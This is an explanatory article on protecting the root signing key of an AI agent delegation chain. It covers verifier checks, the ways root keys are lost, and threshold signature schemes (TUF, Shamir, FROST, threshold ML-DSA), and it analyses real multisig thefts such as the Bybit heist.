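# Protecting the root key of an AI agent trust chain with multiple signatures, activation delays and witness cosigning

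## What does the root key of an agent trust chain control, and how is it lost?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks such as buying goods or changing records on the authority of a person or organisation, called its principal. A shop that receives an order from an agent needs a way to tell whether the principal authorised it. An agent trust chain provides this proof through a sequence of signed statements that runs from the principal, through any agents in between, to the agent that places the order. The chain starts at a root key. No higher key certifies the root key, so everything further down the chain depends on who controls it.

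Root keys and three ways of protecting them predate AI agents. The operator can require several people to sign, delay each new decision before it takes effect, and have independent witnesses cosign a public log of the decisions. How much each protection helps depends on what the key can do and how its owner might lose it.

### Signatures, hashes and delegation

To make digital signatures, a signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then run a calculation to check whether the matching private key signed exactly that message. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key.

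A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. The common SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash from an input of any length. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same hash. Signing software hashes the message when it signs, so the signature stops verifying if someone later adds a zero to a spending limit in the message.

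A valid signature proves only that somebody used a certain private key on a certain message. Zheng and Yang (2026) point out in *CONTINUITY*, a design for carrying security information intact through a series of agent components, that a signature does not establish whether the signer had the authority to make the statement. It also does not show that the key's owner made the signature, or made it willingly.

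Delegation means granting part of your own authority to someone else. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues distinguish it from impersonation, such as when you tell a friend your secret door code. The doorman cannot tell which of you came in, and you cannot shut the friend out without changing the code for yourself. With true delegation, you can withdraw the friend's access separately, and the friend's actions can be traced to them.

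### A purchasing agent and its sub-agent

Suppose a company uses its root key to authorise a purchasing agent. That agent hands a smaller job to a sub-agent, which places an order. The seller receives three signed documents.

| Document | Key that signs it | Key that receives authority | Permission | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First delegation | Company's root key | Purchasing agent's key | Any goods, up to €10,000 per order; may delegate once more | 31 December |
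| Second delegation | Purchasing agent's key | Sub-agent's key | Office supplies, up to €1,000 per order | 8 June |
| Order | Sub-agent's key | None | Printer paper for €640 | On use |

The seller's verifier, the software that decides whether to honour the order, already holds the company's root public key, perhaps from a contract or a directory. The checks it then makes, listed here, condense a much longer list in *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), a draft proposed as an internet standard.

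1. The order's signature is valid under the sub-agent's public key. The order names this seller, and the seller has not met its serial number before, so it is not a copy of an old order.
2. The second delegation names the sub-agent's key as recipient, and its signature is valid under the purchasing agent's key.
3. The first delegation names the purchasing agent's key as recipient, and its signature is valid under the root public key.
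4. Neither delegation has expired, and neither bears an issue date in the future.
5. No revocation covers either agent. A revocation is a signed statement that withdraws a key or a delegation before its expiry date.
6. The chain has no more links than the first delegation allows.
7. Each delegation grants no more than the one above it. Here €1,000 is less than €10,000, office supplies are a kind of goods, and 8 June comes before 31 December.
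8. The order fits within the last delegation.

The seller refuses if any check fails. The order of the checks varies between designs. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), for example, the verifier starts at the acting agent and works up to the root.

The seventh check, on narrowing, has to cover every neighbouring pair of delegations. Singla gives the example of a chain with spending limits of 250, 300 and 200. The last agent's limit is lower than the first's, but the chain is invalid because the middle agent's limit is higher than its parent's.

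Narrowing permissions at each delegation limits what a misbehaving agent can do. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, traces the idea to capability theory, a branch of operating-system research in which the holder of a permission can derive a weaker one to pass on but never a stronger one. If A₁ is the set of actions that the first delegation permits, A₂ the set for the second, and so on, then the agent at the end of the chain can take at most the actions that every delegation permits, A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ. So a thief who takes the sub-agent's key can buy only office supplies, for up to €1,000 at a time, until 8 June or until somebody revokes the key. The total could still be large, since a limit per order does not limit the number of orders.

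### The same checks with a stolen root key

Now suppose the thief has copied the root private key. The thief generates a key pair for a new agent and uses the root key to sign a delegation that lets the agent buy any goods, up to €2 million per order, for ten years. The new agent orders €900,000 of laptops for delivery to a rented warehouse.

The order's signature is valid because the thief's agent made it. The delegation names that agent's key, and its signature is valid under the root public key because the real root key produced it. The dates are in order. No revocation covers the agent, since nobody at the company knows it exists. The chain has only one link, so it is within any length limit, and the narrowing check passes because there is no earlier delegation to compare. The €900,000 order is also below the €2 million limit. The seller ships the laptops unless one of its own rules outside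 the chain, such as a credit limit for that customer, stops the order.

A₁ bounds every set in the chain, and nothing bounds A₁ except the choice of whoever holds the root key. Zheng and Yang write that "Monotonicity cannot secure an attacker-chosen origin", where monotonicity is the rule that authority may only stay the same or shrink. They built a prototype that blocked all 128 combinations of fault and business setting in their test suite. When they switched off only the check on where a chain begins, 16 of the 128 got through, including chains that an ordinary component had started for itself. These were simulated attacks they designed themselves, so the count doesn't estimate real-world risk, but in these tests the checks further down the chain did not compensate for an unchecked origin.

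An attacker who gets a lesser key can do much less damage than one who gets the root key. In *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for authorising individual agent actions, an attacker with the key that confirms a user's presence can fake that confirmation but cannot forge the root authorisation. An attacker with the root signer's key defeats the design's central guarantee.

The seller also has to trust that the root public key belongs to the company. Nothing in the chain can prove this, because the chain's validity depends on that key. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore lists the registry that admits signers among the things its verifier must trust, along with the signer's private key and the verifier's code.

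### What an attacker can do from the top

The obvious use of a stolen root key is to issue new delegations. The thief can authorise any number of agents, each with its own key.

The thief may also be able to replace the root key. If the current root key signs the announcement of its successor, the thief can name their own key as the successor and lock the company out. Some systems instead have the seller look up the root public key through the company's web domain. The thief then needs control of the domain as well, but the lookup also exposes the company to attackers who control only the domain. *AIP* (2026), which describes a different protocol from Singla's with the same initials, acknowledges that its domain-based identities inherit the weaknesses of the domain name system, including hijacking.

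A thief who has the root key can also revoke agents. Under Singla's rules, the root principal can revoke a single agent, or every agent under its authority with one signed statement, and their credentials become invalid immediately. The registry must then also refuse to register new agents for that principal. A thief who wants money would avoid revoking every agent, because that would disable the forged agents along with the legitimate ones, but a saboteur would not. A more careful thief could revoke only the agent that the company uses to monitor its spending.

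The signer fills in a delegation's issue date, so a thief with the root key can backdate new delegations, which makes it harder to recover from the theft. Singla's verifier rejects a delegation dated more than 30 seconds in the future, but it sets no limit on how old the date can be, provided the delegation has not expired. If the key is stolen on 3 March and the company asks its sellers to ignore everything the key signed after that day, the thief can date a new delegation to February. Without an independent record of when a delegation first existed, a seller cannot tell the company's signatures from the thief's.

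### Five ways to lose a root key

**Theft** gives an attacker a working copy of the key, often while the owner still has the original. In the best-documented recent case, the key signed login tokens for email rather than agent delegations, but the mechanism is the same. In May and June 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, used a Microsoft key to sign tokens that let it read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open business and government mail too.

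The forged tokens had valid signatures, so signature checks did not flag them. The US State Department noticed the intrusion because it had set up its own alert on a log of mailbox reads that was available only with a premium licence. Microsoft took another ten days to work out that somebody was signing tokens with its key. It drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, but nine months later it still did not know how or when the key was stolen.

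In **deception**, an attacker persuades an honest signer to sign something harmful. The signature is genuine, and the signer still has the key. Bucci and colleagues describe a mild everyday form they call "May I?" fatigue, in which a user whose agent keeps asking for permission starts to click OK without thinking. A finance director who holds the root key and renews dozens of routine delegations a month could make the same mistake.

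Under **coercion**, the signer knows what the document contains but signs because of a threat from a criminal or from an official with the power to compel them. Clearer screens and better training help against deception but not against coercion. Under either deception or coercion, the attacker must return to the signer for each new signature, whereas a thief with a copy of the key can keep signing until sellers stop accepting it.

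**Insider abuse** starts from access or knowledge that the organisation itself gave, so defences against outsiders hardly apply. In February 2026 South Korean investigators reported on a breach at Coupang, the country's leading online retailer. Asia Business Daily reports that a former engineer had taken a signing key and forged the electronic passes that open customer accounts, exposing about 33.67 million items of personal data. The engineer had helped to build the login system, and Coupang had not promptly cancelled the engineer's signing key on departure (The Star, *South Korea blames Coupang data breach on management failure, not sophisticated attack*, 2026). The privacy regulator later imposed a record fine, and its chair blamed "negligent management" and said that no sophisticated hacking was involved (Fortune, *South Korea fines Coupang record 409 million for data breach*, 2026).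 The case also counts as theft, since the engineer took the key.

A key can also be **destroyed or unavailable** without any attack. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, had to void its 2025 election after losing part of a key. Three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the result, and the count needed all three parts. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee irretrievably lost his. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement reproduced in the mailing-list post *When your security is too secure*.

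That was a decryption key. If our company lost its root signing key instead, little would happen at first, since the seller needs only the public key to check existing delegations. But the company could not renew the purchasing agent's authority after 31 December. It also could not sign a revocation, so if a thief took the purchasing agent's key in July, the company could not use the root key to stop orders of up to €10,000 for the rest of the year. And it would have to persuade each seller to accept a new root key without a signature from the old one. Safeguards that make a root key harder to misuse can make this kind of loss more likely, as the three trustees found.

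### What a verifier can check

In four of these cases the seller sees the same thing, a valid signature from the root key. A safeguard can change the seller's decision only if it changes what the seller receives or requires. A safeguard is a protocol feature if a verifier that follows the protocol rejects authority that lacks it. It is an operational practice if people follow it but the verifier cannot check it from the data it receives. If a company that ignores the safeguard could send the seller exactly the same bytes as a company that observes it, and have them accepted, the safeguard is an operational practice.

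*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), a protocol for recording which human authorised an agent's task, contains an example of each. Expiry is a protocol feature because one of the verifier's seven steps compares the expiry date with the current time, and an expired authorisation fails. The specification also requires implementers to store private keys in a secrets manager or in secure hardware such as a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key without releasing it. None of the seven steps can detect whether they did, because a signature is the same whether its key was kept in a vault or in a text file. Secure storage is therefore an operational practice here.

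Protocol features have a weakness too, since they work only when verifiers implement them. *AIP* calls verifier compliance "an operational concern, not a cryptographic guarantee". Its identity documents can point to a list of revoked keys, but no reference implementation makes verifiers check it.

A protocol can offer some protection against theft of the signing key, although Dalugoda excludes such theft from the threat model as "an operational security problem, not a protocol problem". Suppose the company decides that two directors must approve every delegation from the root. If they approve it in a meeting and a single key then signs, the seller receives one ordinary signature and cannot tell whether the meeting took place. If instead each director has a key and the seller's verifier refuses any delegation that lacks either signature, the rule is part of the protocol, and a thief who has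 stolen one director's key cannot authorise anything with it.

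## How can a root authority require several signatures?

If two directors must both sign, the company can't authorise anything while either is ill or has lost a key. A threshold rule reduces this risk by letting any m of n signers act. Suppose the company in the purchasing example gives five directors a part in its root and requires any three to sign, a 3-of-5 threshold.

The company can implement this rule in three ways. It can give each director a separate key and have the seller count signatures. It can split a single key into five pieces and rejoin three of them each time it signs. Or three directors can compute a signature together from their pieces without rejoining them. The choice affects what the seller can check, how the company replaces a director, and how easily it can move to signatures that resist quantum computers.

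### Counting separate signatures

The Update Framework (TUF), begun in 2009, is a specification that software publishers use to protect updates from tampering. Its root keys sign a file, root.json, that names the keys allowed to sign everything else, so they do much the same job as the root of an agent trust chain. The file contains a version number, an expiry date, a list of public keys and, for each role in the system, which keys may sign and how many must. The root is one of these roles, so the company's file would list the five directors' keys for it, with a threshold of three.

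To check a signed document, a verifier looks up the threshold and the permitted keys in the root file it already trusts. It checks each signature against the key listed for it and rejects the document if fewer than three are valid. It must count each key only once, or a thief with one director's key could sign three times. TUF identifies a key by its SHA-256 hash and has the verifier recompute that hash, so the same key cannot be listed under more than one ID.

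The seller still needs an authentic first copy of the root file, just as it previously needed the right root public key. TUF clients get theirs packaged with the software. In TUF the root signs only lists of keys, but an agent protocol could apply the same signature threshold directly to a delegation. The purchasing agent's delegation would then carry three directors' signatures instead of one.

### Changing the list

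When a director leaves, the company publishes a new version of the root file. Under TUF's rules, a verifier that trusts version N accepts version N+1 only if enough of the keys listed in each version have signed it. If version 1 has a threshold of two and version 2 has a threshold of three, version 2 needs signatures from at least two keys listed in version 1 and at least three listed in version 2.

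A key on both lists counts towards both totals. Suppose version 7 lists directors A, B, C, D and E, and version 8 replaces E with F. Signatures from A, B and C are enough. If the company replaced all five directors at once, it would need six signatures, three from the old board and three from the new.

Signatures from the old keys authorize the new file, and signatures from the new keys guard against a mistake in listing them. If the company lists keys that nobody can use, the new file cannot reach its own threshold, so sellers reject it and keep the old one. A seller that has missed several changes checks them in order, version 5 against version 4, then 6 against 5. The version number must rise by exactly one each time, which prevents an attacker from giving the seller an old list.

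This procedure lets the company recover from the theft of one or two keys, since the other directors can sign a list without them. A thief with three keys can sign a version 8 that names only the thief's own keys. The thief also holds those new keys, and so can supply the new signatures the procedure requires. If the company still has the original keys, it can sign its own version 8, but then two valid versions exist and each seller keeps whichever it receives first. The company has to contact every seller by some other route. In software updates, where the attacker has probably already installed malware, The Update Framework describes safe recovery at this point as "nearly impossible".

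Removing a stolen key also protects only those sellers that have fetched the new list. An attacker who controls a seller's downloads can withhold version 8 until version 7 expires. Retired keys remain useful to a thief for even longer, because TUF lets clients catch up after a long absence. A seller that last updated at version 4 will accept a version 5 signed by version 4's keys, even if version 4 has expired. A thief who has three of those keys and controls the seller's downloads can therefore make it accept a false version 5 and false later versions. Directors have good reason to destroy their old keys, although no verifier can check that they did.

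### Splitting one key with Shamir's scheme

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret in 1979. It relies on the fact that three points fix a curve of the form s + a₁x + a₂x², whereas two points leave it open. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, give the version that signing systems use. A dealer, meaning whoever creates the key, takes the private key s, picks a₁ and a₂ at random, and forms

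f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² (mod p)

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number p. The first director receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(5). The private key is f(0), which nobody receives. For a threshold of m the polynomial has degree m − 1.

Real systems use a prime of about 76 digits, but p = 17 is enough to show the method. With s = 11, a₁ = 8 and a₂ = 7, the five shares are 9, 4, 13, 2 and 5. For example, the second share comes from f(2) = 11 + 16 + 28 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 17.

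To recover the key, any three directors multiply their shares by weights and add the results. The weight for director i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other two directors j. For directors 1, 2 and 3 this gives

- λ₁ = (2 × 3) / ((2 − 1)(3 − 1)) = 3
- λ₂ = (1 × 3) / ((1 − 2)(3 − 2)) = −3
- λ₃ = (1 × 2) / ((1 − 3)(2 − 3)) = 1

and so s = 3 × 9 − 3 × 4 + 1 × 13 = 28, which leaves 11. Directors 2, 3 and 4 have weights 6, −8 and 3. Their sum is 24 − 104 + 6 = −74, which also leaves 11.

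A thief with only the first two shares cannot narrow down the key. The thief knows that the key is 27 − 12 + y, or 15 + y, where y is the missing third share. But y could be any of 17 values, and each gives a different key, so all 17 keys remain possible.

To use the key, the company needs a machine to collect three shares, compute s and sign. Malware on that machine can copy the key and then sign without the directors. The threshold protects the key only in storage, so the method suits a backup copy better than a key that signs every month. The dealer is a similar weak point. Connolly and colleagues write that the directors must trust the dealer to generate good random numbers, keep the secret values confidential, and delete them after handing out the shares.

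Plain splitting also cannot detect a bad share. If director 2 hands in 5 instead of 4, the sum is 8 instead of 11, and the directors can't tell from the result who was at fault. The appendix on key generation by Connolly and colleagues addresses part of this problem by having the dealer publish values that each director can use to check their share on receipt.

### Signing without assembling the key

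FROST lets several key holders sign together without assembling the whole key. It produces Schnorr signatures, a type that includes the widely used Ed25519. Connolly and colleagues specify the protocol in RFC 9591, which is an informational document and not an internet standard.

Schnorr signatures use a fixed public point B on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply B by a private number s to get the public key PK = s·B, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from PK with an ordinary computer. A single signer produces a signature as follows.

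1. Pick a fresh random number r and compute R = r·B.
2. Hash R, the public key and the message to get a number c, called the challenge.
3. Compute z = r + c·s. The signature is the pair (R, z).

The verifier recomputes c and checks that z·B = R + c·PK. The private key enters z only through multiplication by the public number c and one addition, so several people can each compute a part of z and add the parts together.

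FROST takes two rounds and uses a coordinator, who passes messages between the signers and has no secrets. In round one, each of the three directors picks two fresh secret numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator the points Dᵢ = dᵢ·B and Eᵢ = eᵢ·B. The directors can do this before anyone has chosen the message.

In **round two**, the coordinator sends each director the message and the complete list of points. Each director then computes

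- a binding factor ρᵢ for every signer, by hashing the public key, the message, the list of points and that signer's number
- the joint point R, by adding up Dᵢ + ρᵢ·Eᵢ for all three signers
- the challenge c, exactly as a lone signer would
- a signature share zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + c·λᵢ·skᵢ, where skᵢ is the director's Shamir share and λᵢ is the weight from the reconstruction above

The coordinator adds the three signature shares to get z. The weighted key shares sum to s, so z = r + c·s even though no machine has computed s. Here r is the sum of the directors' one-time numbers dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ.

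The toy shares show that the sums agree. Suppose the challenge is 2 and the directors' one-time numbers come to 6, 14 and 2.

| Director | Key share | Weight | One-time number | Signature share (mod 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 + 2 × 3 × 9 = 60, leaves 9 |
| 2 | 4 | −3 | 14 | 14 − 2 × 3 × 4 = −10, leaves 7 |
| 3 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 2 + 2 × 1 × 13 = 28, leaves 11 |

The signature shares add up to 27, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17. A single signer who held the whole key, 11, would get the same result. With a one-time number of 22, which leaves a remainder of 5, that signer would compute 5 + 2 × 11 = 27, which also leaves 10.

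The binding factors tie each signature share to one message and one set of points, so an attacker cannot combine shares from different signing sessions. This prevents forgery attacks to which earlier threshold versions of Schnorr were vulnerable. Each director must also keep their one-time numbers secret and use them only once, because reusing them can give the other participants enough equations to solve for that director's key share.

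According to Connolly and colleagues, FROST resists forgery even if the coordinator and two of the three required signers are corrupt. But a corrupt coordinator can still ask honest directors to sign a harmful message. The RFC recommends that signers check what they are signing, so that they don't act as "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". FROST also doesn't guarantee that a signing session will finish. If a chosen director doesn't respond or sends a bad share, the session fails and the coordinator has to start again, perhaps with a different set of three directors. A wrapper protocol called ROAST adds that guarantee.

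The directors also need a way to get their shares. A dealer can split the key and give each director a share, but then the whole key has existed in one place at least once. With a distributed key generation protocol, the directors create the shares jointly and nobody ever has the whole key.

### What the seller can see and check

A seller checks a FROST signature the same way as any other Schnorr signature and learns nothing about how many people took part. This is convenient if the seller's software has room for only one root signature. But the seller cannot insist on a threshold, because a company that kept its whole key on one laptop could send exactly the same bytes. By the test in the previous section, that makes the threshold an operational practice. FROST still protects the company from a thief with two shares, whatever the seller does.

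Listing separate keys makes the signature threshold part of the protocol, but the seller can still only count keys. One director could hold three of the five keys, and the seller couldn't tell from the signatures.

| | Separate signatures | Split key, rejoined to sign | FROST |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller receives | Three or more signatures, checked against a list | One signature | One signature |
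| When one whole root key exists | Never | At creation and at each use | At creation if a dealer makes it, otherwise never |
| Who signed, as seen later | The signatures name the keys | Only company records show it | Only company records show it |
| How a director is replaced | Every seller needs a new list | New shares, same public key | New shares, same public key |
| Can the seller enforce 3-of-5? | Yes | No | No |

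After a bad delegation, investigators want to know whose keys signed it. A list of signatures shows them immediately, but it also shows an extortionist which directors to threaten. In FROST, the coordinator can check each director's signature share against that director's public value during signing and identify anyone who sends an invalid one. The finished signature contains no record of the individual shares. *Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) describes a Silence Laboratories product that binds the signing group's identity to a standard-format post-quantum signature. An ordinary verifier does not look for that binding, so it would help an auditor more than a seller who runs only the ordinary check.

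Replacing a director is easier with a split key, because the public key can stay the same. The group creates new shares from a new random polynomial with the same s. With 11 + 3x + 5x², for instance, directors 1, 2 and 3 get 2, 3 and 14 in place of 9, 4 and 13. If a thief stole director 1's old share and later steals the new shares of directors 2 and 3, the weighted sum is 27 − 9 + 14 = 32, which is 15 modulo 17 instead of the correct key, 11.

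Three old shares still give 11, however, so the directors must delete their old shares. If a thief already has three, only a new public key will help. The US standards agency's call for designs, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), requires submitters to discuss how their schemes would recover from attackers who move from one signer to the next.

### The odds for three of five

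How much safer is a 3-of-5 root than a single key? Suppose that over some period a thief compromises each key with probability 0.05, and that each theft is independent of the others. These figures are for illustration and do not come from measurements. The root falls if the thief gets three, four or five keys:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The factors 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four keys out of five. A single key has a 0.05 probability of being compromised, so the threshold cuts the risk by a factor of about 43.

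The earlier figure of 0.0012 depends heavily on the assumption that the directors are compromised independently. If they all use the same model of signing device, or approve documents on the same screen, one flaw can expose all of them. If a shared flaw does so with probability 0.01, the probability that the root is compromised is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 0.011. That is nearly ten times the earlier figure, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the shared flaw.

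The threshold also affects whether the company can sign when it needs to. If each director is independently unavailable with probability 0.1, signing fails when three or more are unavailable:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The same calculation for other thresholds shows how these risks trade off.

| Rule | Root falls, independent thefts | Root falls, with shared cause | Signing fails |
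|---|---|---|---|
| Single key | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.27 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0012 | 0.011 | 0.0086 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00003 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.0000003 | 0.010 | 0.41 |

With the shared cause included, going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 reduces the risk of theft only from 0.011 to 0.010, while signing fails more than nine times as often. The gain would be large if thefts were independent. A company with five directors would do better to give them different devices than to require a fourth signature. The 3-of-3 row shows the arrangement that caused the cryptologists' election to fail. Directors can also be unavailable for a shared reason, such as a network outage or a public holiday, so the 0.0086 chance that 3-of-5 signing fails is optimistic too.

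The risk also grows the longer the keys stay in use. If each key has a 0.05 chance of being stolen per year and the company never changes its keys, then after five years a thief has any given key with probability 0.23 and at least three of them with probability 0.08. If every director gets a new key each year and every seller switches promptly, the probability that a thief gets at least three working keys during the five years falls to about 0.006. Neither the 0.08 nor the 0.006 includes the risk that a shared cause exposes several keys at once.

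### Post-quantum signatures

An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could compute s from the public key in any Schnorr system without any of the shares, so the threshold would not protect the key. FROST is not designed to prevent this. Brandão and Peralta note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035, although organisations could still use them alongside a post-quantum scheme. A company that wants a root key created today to last ten years already has to plan for the change.

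One of the main replacements is ML-DSA, which NIST has standardised as FIPS 204. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) lists its signatures at 2,420, 3,309 or 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level, against 64 bytes for Ed25519. The paper also notes that ML-DSA has no built-in way to merge several signatures into one. Three directors' signatures at the middle level would take 9,927 bytes. Sending that much data might be a burden on every small payment, but a root signs rarely and a seller can store a delegation after checking it once.

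Joint signatures are much harder to produce with ML-DSA than with Schnorr. As in Schnorr signing, an ML-DSA signer adds a one-time secret to a multiple of the private key, but the result has to be small. If it is too large, the signer discards it, because it could leak information about the key, and tries again. Celi, del Pino and colleagues explain in *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* that a group must agree whether to discard a candidate without its members showing it to one another. Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues add in *Quorus* that combining many signers' contributions makes the result larger. Some earlier designs avoided these difficulties by giving up compatibility. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), one approach hid the shares under so much random noise that signatures grew to about 17 KB, and another, Ringtail, produced signatures that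 standard verifiers cannot check.

Newer designs produce signatures that an unmodified ML-DSA verifier accepts. The design by Celi and colleagues supports up to six signers, enough for a 3-of-5 root. Each signer exchanges between 21 and 1,050 kB per signature on average, and a signing attempt takes less than a second even when the signers are on different continents. The protocol by Bienstock and colleagues allows any number of signers if most of them are honest, but it needs many more rounds of messages.

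*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) also allows any number of signers. It needs only two rounds after some preparatory work, or one round if the signers rely on a trusted hardware enclave. The group must replace its key after about 16,000 signatures, but a root that signs a hundred documents a year would take more than 160 years to reach that limit. A small board is more constrained by the two-round version's need for 2m − 1 contributors to each one-time number, which means all five directors when the threshold m is three.

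The security analysis is also new. Kao and Chang prove that any scheme that builds standard ML-DSA signatures from an openly revealed sum of one-time numbers leaks a little of the key with each signature. At the middle security level, an attacker can recover the key after about a billion signatures. The limit of 16,000 guards against a second leak. Their estimate that this limit is enough depends partly on a model. Without the model, they can prove only that the strongest known attack takes about 2⁴⁹ to 2⁵⁸ steps, far below the usual target of 2¹²⁸.

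No standard for threshold ML-DSA exists yet. The NIST call, published in January 2026, gathers designs for public analysis and does not select a winner. NIST received 60 write-ups on threshold signing, encryption and related tools across three preview rounds that ended in October. Three of them describe threshold signing for ML-DSA: Mithril (the design by Celi and colleagues), Quorus and TALUS. Teams still have to submit full specifications and code, and NIST had not confirmed the deadlines by November. Brandão and Peralta expected a first report in about 2027.

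A company that uses a list of separate signatures does not have to wait for any of this, because each director can sign with ordinary ML-DSA software and the seller counts the signatures as before. Each key entry in TUF names its own signature scheme, and adopters can define new ones, so one list can contain keys of different types. The company can replace three directors' Ed25519 keys with ML-DSA keys one at a time, using the usual procedure for changing the list. Only two keys are then vulnerable to a quantum computer, and an attacker who derives both is still one signature short. A FROST root cannot be changed one director at a time, because the directors would have to adopt a new signing protocol together and every seller would need a new public key.

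A mixed list also protects against a flaw in ML-DSA itself. One mathematical discovery could expose every key that relies on the same signature scheme. With two ML-DSA keys, two keys from NIST's hash-based signature standard and one Ed25519 key, a break in any one scheme would give an attacker at most two of the three signatures needed.

Sellers need software that can verify ML-DSA before the company relies on the new keys. They also need to fetch the new list before a quantum computer can break Ed25519, because a seller still on the old list would accept a successor list signed with three Ed25519 keys that an attacker had derived.

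## How do attackers obtain enough valid signatures?

Attackers who have beaten real signature thresholds often found one weak point that gave them several signatures at once. The odds calculated for a 3-of-5 root don't cover this case, because they apply to a thief who steals keys one at a time. The best records of real attacks come from cryptocurrency, where groups of signers guard large sums and thefts remain visible on a public ledger.

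*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency thefts over four years, attributes 65.6% of the money lost in 2023, 74.6% in 2024 and 70.8% in 2025 to attacks on people and working practices rather than faults in program code. A few huge thefts dominate these figures. The largest, from the exchange Bybit, accounts for 18.4% of all losses in the study. The totals can't be used to estimate how often a signature threshold fails, but individual cases show how it happens.

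In each of these five thefts the attackers met the threshold by exploiting something that the signers had in common.

| Theft | Signatures required | What the signers had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | One company held four keys and could obtain a fifth signature |
| Radiant Capital, October 2024 | 3 of 11 | Computers that the same malware could infect |
| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 | One supplier's website |
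| Drift, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | A team that the attackers had befriended |
| Chainflip, November 2026 | 100 of 150 | The same networking software |

### Bybit: three signatures through one website

Bybit kept ether, Ethereum's currency, in a wallet that released money only when at least three people signed. The signers handled each transfer on the website of Safe, a supplier of multi-signature wallets, and signed it on hardware wallets, small devices that store a key and have their own screens.

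The wallet was a smart contract, a program that runs on the Ethereum network. One part held the money, and the other contained the rules, including the signature check. The first part read the second's address from its own first storage slot, so anyone who could overwrite that slot could replace the rules.

Safe and the security firm Mandiant traced how the attack began, according to *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (The Hacker News, 2025). *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the signing stage from the altered script and the public ledger.

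1. On 4 February 2025 a Safe developer downloaded a project that posed as a stock-investment simulator, and the attackers broke into the developer's Mac. They took over the developer's open sessions with Safe's cloud provider, which let them skip the second login check. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice.
2. On 19 February, by the timeline in *RiskTagger* (2025), they altered a script on Safe's website and put contracts of their own on Ethereum.
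3. On 21 February Bybit's signers opened a routine transfer. The script worked normally for other customers, but for Bybit's wallet it saved a copy of the transfer and put a different transaction in its place.
4. The signer approved the substitute on the hardware wallet.
5. The script restored the original transfer, attached the signature from the substitute, and passed both on for the next signer.
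6. With three signatures in hand, the attackers sent the substitute to the network themselves. The malicious code disappeared from Safe's website two minutes later, according to Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*.

Rivas and colleagues infer that the signers saw the intended transfer in their browsers. The hardware wallets received the substitute transaction, whose data people cannot easily read. They compared how the two transactions would look on some common wallets and found small differences among long strings of digits and letters. The most important was in a field named "operation", which contained 1 where an ordinary transfer has 0. The 1 makes the wallet contract run another contract's code as if it were its own. A signer who noticed it might still have approved the transaction, because Bybit had made a legitimate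 transfer with a 1 in that field on 14 January.

In the Bybit theft, the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on the device, according to an expert cited in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Engineers call this blind signing. Checking might not have helped everyone, since the user studies in *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) found that people misunderstand raw signing data and trust the screens that show it too much.

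The substitute transaction ran a function in one of the attackers' contracts, with the amount set to zero. The function was called "transfer" and took the same inputs as the standard function of that name for sending tokens, but it wrote the "recipient" address into the first slot of the wallet's storage instead. From then on, the wallet ran the attackers' code. The attackers took 401,347 ether and several related tokens. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

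The signature check worked correctly, since the contract required three valid signatures and received them. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had infected several signers' devices. Bybit announced that the investigators it hired had found no sign of a break-in on those devices, and The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that they traced the attack to Safe, a separate company. The attackers therefore obtained all three signatures by compromising one Safe developer's laptop.

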